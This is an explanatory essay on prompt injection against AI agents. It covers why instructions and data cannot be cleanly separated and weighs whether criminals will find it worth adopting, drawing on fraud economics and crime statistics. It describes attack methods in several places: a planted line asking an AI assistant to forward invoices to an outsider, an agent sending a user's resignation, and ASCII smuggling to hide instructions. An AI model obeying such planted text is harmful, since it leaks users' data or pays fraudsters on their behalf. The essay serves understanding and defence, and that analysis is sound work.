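# Prompt injection against AI agents and whether attackers will adopt it

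## How prompt injection works and why agents are exposed to it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will process, and the model follows them instead of the instructions of its user or developer. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models connected to tools, meaning functions they can call to do things like send mail, open a web page or make a payment. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that agents keep track of earlier turns and plan over several steps, and argues that every such ability gives attackers more to target.

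Criminals who want money or passwords mostly get them through social engineering, which means deceiving a person into doing what the attacker wants. Phishing is social engineering by message, usually to get someone to reveal a password, make a payment or run a program. As CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines it, the sender poses as a trustworthy colleague, acquaintance or organisation. Business email compromise is a related but costlier fraud in which the criminal uses a false or hijacked business identity to redirect a payment, for example by writing as a known supplier with new bank details.

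People now hand some of their reading to agents, and criminals may start writing for the agent if it reads a message first and can act on it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, describes a possible attacker who targets the agent "instead of phishing humans". But the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that AI also makes it possible to deceive people faster, on a larger scale and more believably. Criminals whose phishing keeps improving have less reason to switch to attacking agents. Some may combine the two in one message that tries to deceive a person and also carries an instruction for an agent.

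### One stretch of text

An agent works in a loop. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. The software around the model builds a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request, in that order. The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and generates more tokens. If those tokens form a tool call, such as a request to fetch the inbox, the software runs the call and adds the result to the end of the same sequence. The model then runs again on the longer sequence and generates the next step, which may be another tool call or the finished summary.

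After the first turn of that loop, text written by strangers is in the same sequence as text from the developer and the user. Developers try to mark off the outside text with delimiters, labels showing who wrote what, and warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these useful engineering practices that create no hard security boundary. The marks are themselves tokens in the sequence, and training can give a model a strong tendency to respect them but can't guarantee that it will.

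Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to turn this into a theorem. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and it uses the same conversion whoever wrote the token. The word "send" in the user's request and the word "send" in a stranger's email start out as identical numbers. Now suppose some test inside the model has to tell trusted text from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal representations. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest error rate that any test can reach is

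error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart two probability distributions lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap at all). At a distance of 0.9, the best possible test still gets one item in twenty wrong. Untrusted text also feeds into the calculation that selects the next tool call, because the model computes that choice from a weighted mix of everything in the sequence. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside this shared pipeline can guarantee that tool calls and refusals depend on what outside text means and never on how somebody encoded it.

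The theorem establishes less than its title suggests. The overlap is certain for raw embeddings, but Pant and colleagues only assume it in the deeper layers, where the model has already taken context into account. Their security property is also weak, since an agent that obeyed every plainly worded request from a stranger would satisfy it. Finally, the theorem rules out a perfect guarantee but doesn't establish how often attacks would succeed. An attack that works once in two attempts is far more useful to a criminal than one that works once in a million, and both rates are compatible with the theorem.

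Pant and colleagues also list ways around this result. A designer can process trusted and untrusted text in separate pipelines, block untrusted text from influencing control decisions, or have an outside program that the model cannot override decide on tool calls. *ASIDE* (2025) is an attempt to build some separation into the model itself by rotating the embeddings of data, so that the same word is represented by different numbers depending on whether it is part of an instruction or data. Models with this change scored better on a measure of separation, even without dedicated safety training.

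Even if labels perfectly identified instructions, an agent would still need a way to decide which of the instructions it finds it may act on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and security firms, points out that agents often have to follow instructions they find during a task. Tool descriptions and add-on "skills" are instructions of this kind. Similarly, a user who tells an agent to install a program by following the project's own guide wants it to obey text that a stranger wrote.

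### Why the database fix does not carry over

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, received a text to translate and instead followed a command inside it. A day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the programmer Simon Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack to which he saw an obvious parallel.

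Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds its query by inserting a visitor's form input directly into a command, so a visitor who types fragments of SQL can get the database to run them. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program gives the database a command with a marked gap, which fixes the command's structure, and the database then fills the gap with the visitor's text without treating any of it as a command.

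Willison hoped for the same solution to prompt injection, with a model that would accept instructions in one field and data in another. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with two such fields, and that commands in the data field still worked on it. Four days after naming the attack, Willison admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he had no idea how to beat it reliably. By April 2023, he had updated his original post to say that the two-field solution looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture.

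*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that SQL has a grammar a parser can use to tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and the same sentence can be information in one setting and an instruction in another. Even when instructions and data are entered in separate fields, the model processes them as one sequence.

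In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it suggests that a cure for prompt injection is coming. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches pushed developers towards better defaults. David C prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. If the model will always be confusable, the sensible course is to limit what it can do. A fixed policy outside the model can do this by checking each tool call before it runs. This is the closest thing agents have to a parameterised query, but it is only a partial equivalent, because a malicious message can still fool the agent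 and the policy only limits what the agent can do next.

Another difference is that SQL injection is deterministic and prompt injection is not, as *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) notes. The same payload, meaning the planted instruction, may work on one run and fail on the next. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent followed the payload.

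### Whose instruction, and whose refusal

Goodside's examples were direct injections, in which the attacker is the person typing to the model. The first public wave of attacks was also direct. Within days of prompt injection getting its name, Twitter users got a recruitment startup's bot to post absurd threats against the president. A thief would gain little from such an attack, because a direct attacker mostly reaches what the application already makes available to its users.

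*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, the version that matters for crime. The attacker places the payload in material the model reads while working, such as an email, document, calendar entry or web page. The user is now the victim, and the attacker never needs access to the victim's system. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on applications they had built themselves. They also noted that it takes less skill and money than other attacks on machine learning, which could give criminals an economic reason to try it.

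Many people use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably. Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something it was trained to refuse. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this confusion leads developers to dismiss prompt injection, because they think a chatbot that recites a napalm recipe only embarrasses its vendor. Brodt and colleagues treat the two as separate steps. Injection gets the attacker's instruction into the text the model reads, and jailbreaking overcomes the model's refusal if there is one. Often the model has no reason to refuse, because the requested action, such as forwarding an email, is routine for an assistant. The attacker only needs the agent to be wrong about who is asking.

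Human workers can usually tell which requests to refuse. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. The worker knows that customers aren't entitled to ask for that. Schneier and Raghavan judged the models of January 2026 "far more gullible than people", and wrote that nobody knows whether a model that takes trusted commands and untrusted input through one channel can ever be immune to prompt injection. Their doubt about immunity has held up better than their judgement of the models' gullibility.

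Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The firm ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with the product's automatic checks switched on. The same scenarios succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its comparable mode. Willison responded that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem for Claude. Seventy-two scenarios is a small sample, and Anthropic says that the risk remains. Still, in late 2026 an agent will not necessarily follow instructions in a stranger's email.

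### What has to hold for harm

A fraudster could target a small firm whose owner uses an AI email assistant by sending an ordinary-looking enquiry with one extra line, which asks any AI assistant to forward recent invoices to an outside address. Nothing happens until the owner asks for a summary of unread mail. The assistant then fetches the messages, and the planted line becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next action. If the model treats the line as part of the mail it is summarising, the owner gets a summary, perhaps with a note about an odd request. If the model treats it as a request to itself, it searches for the invoices, sends them, and then writes the summary.

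If the assistant obeys the planted instructions, it sends private data to an attacker, which is called exfiltration. The attack is zero-click, meaning it needs no action by the victim. The owner has one chance to catch it if the assistant asks before sending, but no chance if the agent is unattended, meaning it reads incoming material and acts without a person approving each step. In OpenAI's own testing, a planted email led the Atlas agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

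Willison's 2025 essay lists three conditions for data theft by prompt injection: the agent has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside. If any one is missing, the attacker can't steal the data. The list has to be broadened slightly to cover fraud and sabotage, because an agent can pay a false bill without leaking anything. The broader conditions are that the agent reads outside text, can reach something valuable, and can act or send data out. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes much the same conditions using two terms: a "source", through which the attacker influences the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

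An email assistant with permission to send meets all three conditions by design. Anyone can write to it, the mailbox is full of private material, and sending email is one of its main purposes. The vendor or the owner can restrict sending, but every restriction makes the assistant less useful.

### Attempt, compliance, loss

An agent that meets the conditions can cause harm, but that doesn't show that criminals are exploiting such agents. The evidence comes at three levels. An attempt means that someone planted a payload, compliance means that an agent obeyed one, and loss means that someone lost money, data reached the wrong people or an account was taken over. The Twitter bot of 2022 drew many attempts and often complied, but it caused no loss beyond the startup's embarrassment.

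Moving from one level to the next takes further evidence. An agent may never read a payload planted on a web page, or the agent that reads it may have access to nothing worth stealing. Compliance in a laboratory shows that an attack is feasible under the test's conditions, which can favor the attacker. OpenAI describes a 2025 prompt injection email, reported by outside researchers, that worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing when the user's prompt told the agent to research the day's emails and check every source that might bear on the topic. That rate is high, but it applies only to that prompt and doesn't show that the attack harmed anyone outside the test.

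Low rates need the same care, because a test with a fixed set of attacks leaves out adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence. The attacks in the Trajectory Labs test had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result of zero in 720 measures resistance to attacks that were built for a different model.

Reports of loss are the most direct evidence of crime but probably the least complete. A phishing victim can often find the message again and show it to the bank, but someone whose AI assistant was hijacked by prompt injection may have only the assistant's summary of their email, with no sign of the attack.

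## Attacker economics: when an agent is worth attacking

Criminals don't use most of the attacks available to them, including many that would work. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain why. It begins with the observation that most internet users ignore most of the security advice they get. In one survey it cites, 90% of people shared passwords across accounts, and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates at the time suggested that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked in a given year.

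Security engineers often assume that a system is only as safe as its weakest point, because an attacker will find that point and use it. Florêncio and Herley accept this for someone with a dedicated enemy, but two billion users can't each have one. A criminal who wants money attacks a crowd, and what counts is the average result across the crowd. In slightly simplified notation, the expected profit from attacking N people is

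profit = (1 − F) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ) − C

Here p is the chance that a given person falls for the attack, and G is what the attacker gains from that person. F is the chance that a bank or another service stops the fraud afterwards, and C is the cost of the whole campaign. If p and G are about the same for everyone, this reduces to

expected profit = attempts × chance of success × value of a success − costs

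where a success means that the attacker also gets past the bank.

Florêncio and Herley apply this to people who use their dog's name as their bank password. They suppose that 1% of customers do so, and that a script could discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attacker then gets into one account for every million people attacked. If a hundred criminals have the same idea, they all break into the same few accounts and have to share the money. The careless customers stay safe because finding them costs more than their few accounts would yield.

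Attackers may ignore a profitable attack if another one pays better. Researchers had shown that a thief could trick a shop's payment terminal into accepting a stolen European bank card without its PIN. Florêncio and Herley saw little reason for criminals to bother, since European shops also accepted American cards, which had no PIN protection.

Even if prompt injection works in a demonstration, it is therefore worth using only if it earns criminals more than it costs across all the mailboxes or web pages involved, and more than they could earn by sending fraudulent messages to people.

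### Wasted effort

Some attacks cost the criminal most when they half succeed. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls a target "viable" if attacking it brings a net gain G, and supposes that attacking anyone else loses C. If a fraction d of the population is viable, attacking everyone pays only when

d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people are viable victims, an attacker profits only when a success earns more than 99 times what a failure costs. If failures cost nothing, the attack is profitable as long as there are some viable victims.

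In the "Nigerian prince" fraud, the first email costs almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a long correspondence that the criminal has to conduct manually. Herley argues that the absurd story is useful because it puts off sceptical people before they waste the criminal's time. In a catalogue of such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money, although the country's name is now widely associated with fraud. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on success rates, and that the story may persist simply because it is cheap and has worked before. The condition on d holds under either explanation.

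An agent that obeys a planted instruction does the rest of the criminal's work, and one that ignores it doesn't take up the criminal's time with correspondence. The criminal therefore has little need to screen out unsuitable targets and can send the instruction even to mailboxes that have no agent. But every extra copy gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

Screening matters again if each attempt takes work, such as researching a company before writing to it. Herley shows that rare victims are then disproportionately hard to exploit. In one of his calculations, cutting the share of viable people from one in ten to one in a hundred reduces the number of victims worth attacking by a factor of almost 24. A criminal also has to find many victims before learning what they have in common. Mass mailing therefore makes more sense than careful selection as long as few companies run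 agents that can make payments and outsiders can't easily tell which ones do.

### The terms for a person and for an agent

Reach is the number of targets that read the message. An email reaches a person if it gets through the filters and the person opens it. To reach an agent, it also has to arrive in a mailbox that an agent reads. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of targets from attacks that take effort for each one. Planting an instruction in a mass mailing is an attack of the first kind. So is planting one on a web page, because the page costs the same to maintain whether ten agents visit it or ten thousand.

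Human fraudsters have an advantage in reliability because they can answer questions, apply pressure or change the story if the victim hesitates. An attacker who plants an instruction usually gets one try, and the agent must both obey the instruction and complete the task. A model may accept the instruction but fail to find the right document or fill in the payment form.

Agents also resemble each other far more than people do. An excuse that fools one accountant may fail on the next, but thousands of customers may run the same assistant on the same model, so a payload that works on one copy may work on many. Herley's scam paper suggests how valuable this is to an attacker. In one example, the number of victims falls by a factor of 17 when the same vulnerable people are divided among 20 different weaknesses instead of sharing one. But uniformity also helps defenders, because a vendor that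 changes the model or adds a check can block the payload for every customer at once, whereas accountants can't all be retrained that quickly. And if criminals share a payload that works reliably, they will all be competing for the same accounts.

The value of a successful attack depends on what the deceived employee or agent can access. An employee may have authority to pay suppliers and can ask colleagues for anything they lack, while an agent is limited to its tools and permissions. Forcepoint, a security company quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), rates an agent that can only summarise web pages as "low-risk". But an agent with access to years of correspondence can search it faster than any deceived employee could.

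Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* explains why turning access into money is harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit money mules, who receive a stolen transfer and send the money on in a way that can't be reversed. Each mule can handle one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce. Herley concludes that bank passwords are plentiful and that the supply of mules limits how much thieves can steal. A criminal who tricks an agent into paying a false invoice still needs an account to receive the money and a way to empty it before the bank reverses the payment.

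Detection can reduce what an attacker gains from a successful attack or end the campaign. People who become suspicious may warn colleagues, and those who have paid may call their bank. An agent that follows the injected instruction may not report it to its owner, which gives the criminal more time. But an agent that recognises the attack can warn its owner immediately, and its vendor may notice the same text reaching many customers. An instruction addressed to an AI assistant is also unusual in an invoice, so filters can search for it, a signal that ordinary fraud lacks.

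### Cheaper attempts and more capable agents

Language models could change several of these terms at once. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) use a similar formula, in which an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a software flaw and building an attack on it. They argue that, until recently, criminals had to choose between attacking many victims and tailoring the attack to each one. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, treats all victims alike because studying each one would take too much human work. A language model can read what is on each machine and look for whatever that victim would pay most to protect.

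Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails from the failed energy company Enron. A language model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of the items it flagged were correct. A conventional scanning tool found slightly over 300, with just under 70% correct. But the conventional tool cost $1.50 to run, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. Another model worked out from the emails that one employee was having an affair, which a blackmailer could have used, but running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

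In these experiments the attacker pays for the model. With prompt injection, the victim's agent does the reading on the victim's subscription, already logged in to the victim's accounts. That removes much of the cost that made the 2025 attacks uneconomic, but the attacker no longer controls which model is used or how well it follows instructions.

Carlini and colleagues also explain why an unreliable model can still be useful to a criminal. If 10% of attempts fail because the model reports a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. A business that used the same model to manage its accounts could not tolerate errors so easily. This reasoning holds only if a failed attempt does no other damage. If one alerts a vendor, the vendor can then block all the others.

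In 2025, checking 200 little-used browser extensions for flaws cost $270 and turned up three serious ones. Carlini and colleagues doubted that attacking such small groups of users would repay the expense. Models have since become much better at finding flaws. In 2026 the blogger lucavauda revisited the formula in *Failure got cheap*, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. That search took about 1,000 runs and cost under $20,000 in total. Lucavauda argues that at about $20 a run, the important question is how many attempts an attacker can afford.

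More attempts don't always help, as lucavauda also points out. An attack is usually a chain of steps, and its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If one of those is zero, every attempt fails. Attempts also aren't independent, because a payload that one copy of a model ignores will probably fail on most other copies too. Sending it to another thousand mailboxes may therefore help much less than a thousand independent attempts would.

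Google applied similar reasoning to prompt injection in April 2026, after a scan of the public web found mostly crude attempts. Its researchers wrote that attackers had regarded indirect injection as "exotic and difficult", and that AI systems often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably even after an attacker had compromised them. The researchers expected this to change soon because more capable agents are more valuable targets, and because criminals are using their own agents to automate their work, which makes attacks cheaper.

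Google's argument covers the cost of an attempt, the value of a success and the agent's ability to finish the job, but not whether the agent will follow the injected instruction. A more capable model may be better at making payments and also better at recognising such instructions, as Anthropic's result of zero successes in 720 attempts suggests. Cheap automation also helps criminals who defraud people by writing to them. If it lowers the cost of both kinds of fraud equally, prompt injection becomes more profitable, but criminals have no new reason to choose it over defrauding people directly.

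### An invoice fraud with one added instruction

An example with invented figures shows how the terms combine. A criminal emails a false invoice to 100,000 business mailboxes, and five people pay. The criminal then considers adding an instruction for agents to the same message.

The instruction makes the email easier to recognise as an attack, so filters catch more of the mail and the attacker loses 15% of the payments from people, or 0.75 of a payment on average. Agents able to act read 5% of the mailboxes, or 5,000, and 1% of those agents, or 50, follow the instruction. Only 1% of those 50 cases end in a payment, because an approval step, a missing permission or a bank's checks stop the rest. The agents therefore add half a payment on average, which is less than the 0.75 lost, so including the instruction leaves the attacker with fewer payments.

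The addition breaks even when the agents' payments make up for the lost ones:

break-even share of mailboxes = 0.75 ÷ (100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01) = 7.5%

If agents obey half as often, the threshold doubles to 15%. If they obey 0.1% of the time, it rises to 75%. Below 0.075%, the addition loses money even if every mailbox has a capable agent.

These sums assume that all payments are the same size and equally easy for the criminal to cash out, and that writing the instruction costs nothing. They also assume that the 5% includes only mailboxes where the email gets past the filters. If the filters also keep 15% of the messages from reaching agents, the break-even share rises to 8.8%.

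The example also assumes that payments through people and through agents simply add up, which may make the threshold too high or too low. If owners stop reading invoices once an agent handles their mail, the criminal has fewer payments from people to lose by adding the instruction, and the threshold falls to about 7%. If owners still read their mail, and every agent that doesn't obey warns its owner about the strange message in time to prevent a payment, the threshold rises to about 13%. If the criminal has only enough mules to handle five payments, any beyond five are worth nothing.

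Even so, combined attacks can pay with far fewer capable agents in use than attacks on agents alone. If the criminal dropped the false invoice and wrote only for agents, he would lose all five payments from people. He would then need capable agents in 50% of the mailboxes to earn as much, even if filters caught none of the extra mail. With the combined message, he would need them in only 7.5%, because it puts just 15% of the existing income at risk. This advantage shrinks as filters get better at treating a planted instruction as a sign of fraud.

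A criminal with no existing fraud to protect can profit from attacking agents alone, even at a very low success rate, if each attempt costs almost nothing. In the example, one mailbox in 200,000 leads to a payment through an agent. If each payment were worth $1,000, the attack would be profitable as long as the criminal spent less than half a cent per mailbox. But attempts always cost something, because someone has to set up the sending system and replace it when defenders block it. Herley observes in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that if spam really cost nothing, it would overwhelm all other internet traffic.

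Criminals would also struggle to tell which side of the threshold they were on. At an average of half a payment per campaign, about 61% of campaigns would earn nothing from agents if the outcome in each mailbox were independent. Because many agents share a model, the real results would probably be more uneven, with long runs of campaigns that earned nothing from agents and an occasional one that worked on many of them. The loss of 0.75 of a payment to filters would be just as hard to detect, because the number of people who pay would vary by more than that between mailings. Some criminals might therefore drop a profitable addition or keep using one that lost them money.

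### Whether criminals wait for the old method to fail

Many criminals may never do this calculation, because they keep to what works until it stops working. Research on software attacks gives this view some support. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) argues that developing a new attack has a large initial cost, so attackers put it off while the old one still earns money. An earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), analysed records of attacks on more than a million computers. The great majority of attacks on any one version of a program used a single flaw, and an attack lasted about two years before a new one replaced it. The pace of new attacks depended on how quickly the software changed, not on knowledge of new flaws.

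This evidence gives good reason to doubt that criminals will adopt prompt injection as soon as researchers show it works. Defrauding people still earns a great deal, and a gang whose income depends on its supply of money mules gains little from a new way to start payments.

In the model from the same research, attackers delay because a new attack is expensive to develop. Turning a software flaw into a working attack, for instance, can take skilled people a long time. Attackers might delay less with prompt injection, because adding a few lines to an email that a criminal already sends is much cheaper, at least while some widely used agents still follow simple injected instructions. If only elaborate payloads work, development becomes expensive again and attackers have the same reason to wait.

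Criminals can also add a method without giving up the old one. Ransomware gangs did this when some victims began restoring their files from backups instead of paying. As Carlini and colleagues describe, newer attacks still encrypt the files but also threaten to publish them. The threat was worth adding even though encryption alone still worked against other victims.

Email fraud could change in the same way. A message that fools only people may earn nothing from a company where an agent handles the invoices, but still work on a company where people do. Criminals also don't all have to make the same decision. Florêncio and Herley note that attackers have different costs, which is why several ways of stealing the same kind of account exist side by side. A gang that already sends millions of emails and has spare money mules could profit from adding an instruction for agents well before most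 others had a reason to try.

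## Crime statistics: what deceiving people still earns

Prompt injection has to compete with what criminals already earn by deceiving people. The fullest public figures on those earnings come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims of online crime. According to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims filed 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before.

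Business email compromise accounted for $3.05 billion of this across 24,768 complaints, or about $123,000 per complaint. Victims filed 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing but reported losses of only $216 million, or about $1,100 per complaint. Part of the gap may arise because the FBI assigns each complaint a single crime type. It defines phishing as unsolicited messages that ask for personal details, financial details or passwords. If a criminal phishes a bookkeeper's password and then uses the mailbox to redirect a payment, the loss may appear only under business email compromise.

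Losses from business email compromise have been fairly stable, at $2.95 billion in 2023 and $2.77 billion in 2024. Phishing complaints are harder to interpret. The total fell by more than a third between 2023 and 2025, while complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064. Such large changes in opposite directions probably reflect who complains, or how the FBI sorts the complaints, more than how much phishing there is.

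Criminals don't keep everything that victims lose. An FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen transfers handled 3,900 incidents in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58%. But that was only about 3% of all losses reported that year.

Two of the team's cases involved the same bank account. In March 2025, a home buyer in Missouri sent over $1.3 million to it after receiving false wire instructions that appeared to come from a title company. The account's owner was also a fraud victim and had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. In April, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank, which already knew about the account, queried the transfer, and the sending bank recalled it.

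### How intruders get into organisations

Breach statistics cover a different part of the crime. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) analyses more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon collects the cases from police forces, forensic firms, law firms, insurers and its own investigators. It counts a case as a breach only if data is shown to have reached someone who had no right to it. A company that pays a false invoice but loses no data may therefore be missing from the count, however large the payment.

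The report's headline figure is that people unintentionally contributed to 62% of breaches. That includes mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong address, as well as deception. Social engineering accounts for 16% of breaches. Verizon also counts how intruders first got in, excluding breaches caused by errors or by insiders abusing their access. Of the remaining breaches, 31% began with software flaws, 16% with phishing and 6% with pretexting, a form of social engineering in which the criminal invents a situation and keeps up a live exchange with the victim, often by phone.

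Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, counts only the intrusions it investigates. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that software flaws were also the most common way in for these intrusions, at 32% in 2025. Phishing by phone call was second at 11%, and email phishing fell to 6%, from 14% a year earlier according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). These percentages cover only investigations in which Mandiant could identify how the attackers got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

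Other samples give quite different results. In Mandiant's investigations of cloud systems, voice phishing led with 23%, while email phishing had 15% and software flaws only 6%, according to SecurityWeek. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026) reports that phishing was the most common way in, used in over a third of the cases where the firm's investigators could tell. Each firm's figures cover only the clients that hire it, and a few busy gangs can shift them. SecurityWeek attributes much of the voice phishing in the cloud cases to two groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider.

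Kutscher attributes the fall in email phishing that Mandiant recorded to better automated controls, and writes that attackers switched to phone calls. Earlier research on software attacks suggested that criminals replace a method only when it stops being profitable. If Kutscher is right, email phishing became less useful to these criminals, and they replaced it with another way of deceiving people rather than with attacks on AI agents.

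### Why people remain exploitable

Verizon describes a common scheme in which the attacker signs an employee up for so many mailing lists that the inbox fills with junk. Someone claiming to be from the help desk then contacts the employee on Microsoft Teams and offers to fix the problem if the employee shares access to the computer. The intruder then works through ordinary support tools, so no malicious program needs to run and security software has little to detect.

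People also follow instructions planted on web pages. In an attack called ClickFix, a page shows a fake CAPTCHA and asks the visitor to run a command that installs malware. This is similar to indirect prompt injection, except that a person carries out the instruction instead of an AI agent. ClickFix made up about 2.7% of the attacks that browser security tools blocked in Verizon's data.

Companies try to train their staff out of such mistakes. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this training at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. Over eight months, they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. They randomly assigned employees to one of several kinds of training, which appeared when someone clicked a bad link, or to a control group that received none. The trained employees'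 failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Having recently completed the annual security course made no significant difference.

In this experiment, the wording of the message, which the criminal chooses, mattered much more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. The training may have had so little effect partly because most people who reached the training page spent a minute or less on it. A longer or better course might do more, but the experiment tested the kinds that employers commonly buy.

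The median click rate across 8,395 simulated email campaigns in Verizon's data was 1.4%. For campaigns by phone call or text message it was close to 2%, though Verizon had only 35 of those. Even the lower rate is enough for an intruder who needs only one employee to click. If 200 employees each have an independent 1.4% chance of clicking, there is a 94% chance that at least one will. A click doesn't always lead to a loss, because the victim may still have to enter a password or approve a payment.

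### Cheaper deception with AI

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular person, on 101 participants in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Generic phishing emails got 12% of their recipients to click, and personalised emails by human experts got 54%. Emails that an AI system researched and wrote without help also got 54%, and those that a person had checked and improved got 56%. The test was too small to distinguish between the last three rates, but it showed that a machine could match an expert's results with a fraction of the labour. It used 2024 models, so it is now mainly a historical benchmark.

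Criminals have since taken up these tools. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that IBM researchers found attackers had used AI in one in four of the breaches they studied over the past year, a 56% increase. For its own report, Verizon worked with Anthropic on records of 793 malicious Claude users whom Anthropic had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the techniques these users sought help with for breaking into a victim's systems, 44% involved phishing, more than any other method.

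It is less clear that AI has made phishing more successful. Phishing's share of breaches has barely moved in several years, and Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report suggests that AI may improve weaker criminals' language without getting more victims to comply. But the number of phishing breaches could still have grown if other breaches grew just as fast. The report also notes that its data leave out fraud against individuals, where AI could be making more of a difference.

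The FBI began labelling complaints as "AI Related" in its 2025 figures. The label covered 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, of which $632 million came from investment fraud. It applies whenever a complaint refers to AI, so the count depends on what victims noticed or suspected. Only 135 complaints about business email compromise had the label. The FBI says that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved, and someone who receives a well-written false invoice has no reason to mention AI.

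Investment fraud shows how AI could make deceiving people more profitable. According to the FBI, criminals use AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its recipient. Conversation used to be the expensive part of such frauds, as it was in Herley's Nigerian prince example. Suppose that a successful fraud brings in $10,000 and that pursuing someone who never pays costs $100. By Herley's formula, the criminal makes money only if more than about one in 100 of the people who reply will pay. If AI cuts the cost of a failed conversation to $1, that threshold falls to about one in 10,000.

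Cheap AI labour makes it worthwhile to pursue many people who were once too unlikely to pay. At present, it may well favour fraud against people over attacks on agents, because the criminals who would use it already have the scripts, contact lists and money mules.

### An injection technique used on people

In February 2026, criminals used ASCII smuggling, a technique from prompt injection research, in ordinary fraud on a very large scale. Microsoft (2026) described the case that September in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*. ASCII smuggling hides text in characters that people can't see but software can process. Security researchers made it well known during 2025 as a way to slip instructions to AI assistants.

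Microsoft's researchers built a detector for emails that might carry hidden instructions, and excluded some harmless messages that kept triggering it. Most of the remaining matches came from email security systems, mailbox providers and people testing the technique. The detector matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day.

Nearly all of the new messages advertised business loans and lines of credit, and they came from roughly 150 domains with names like those of small finance companies. The senders used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email marketing service. At first they sent between 1 and 2.37 million emails per weekday, peaking on 26 February, and almost none at weekends. By late March weekday volume had fallen by about 80%, and heavy use of the technique ended after 15 May.

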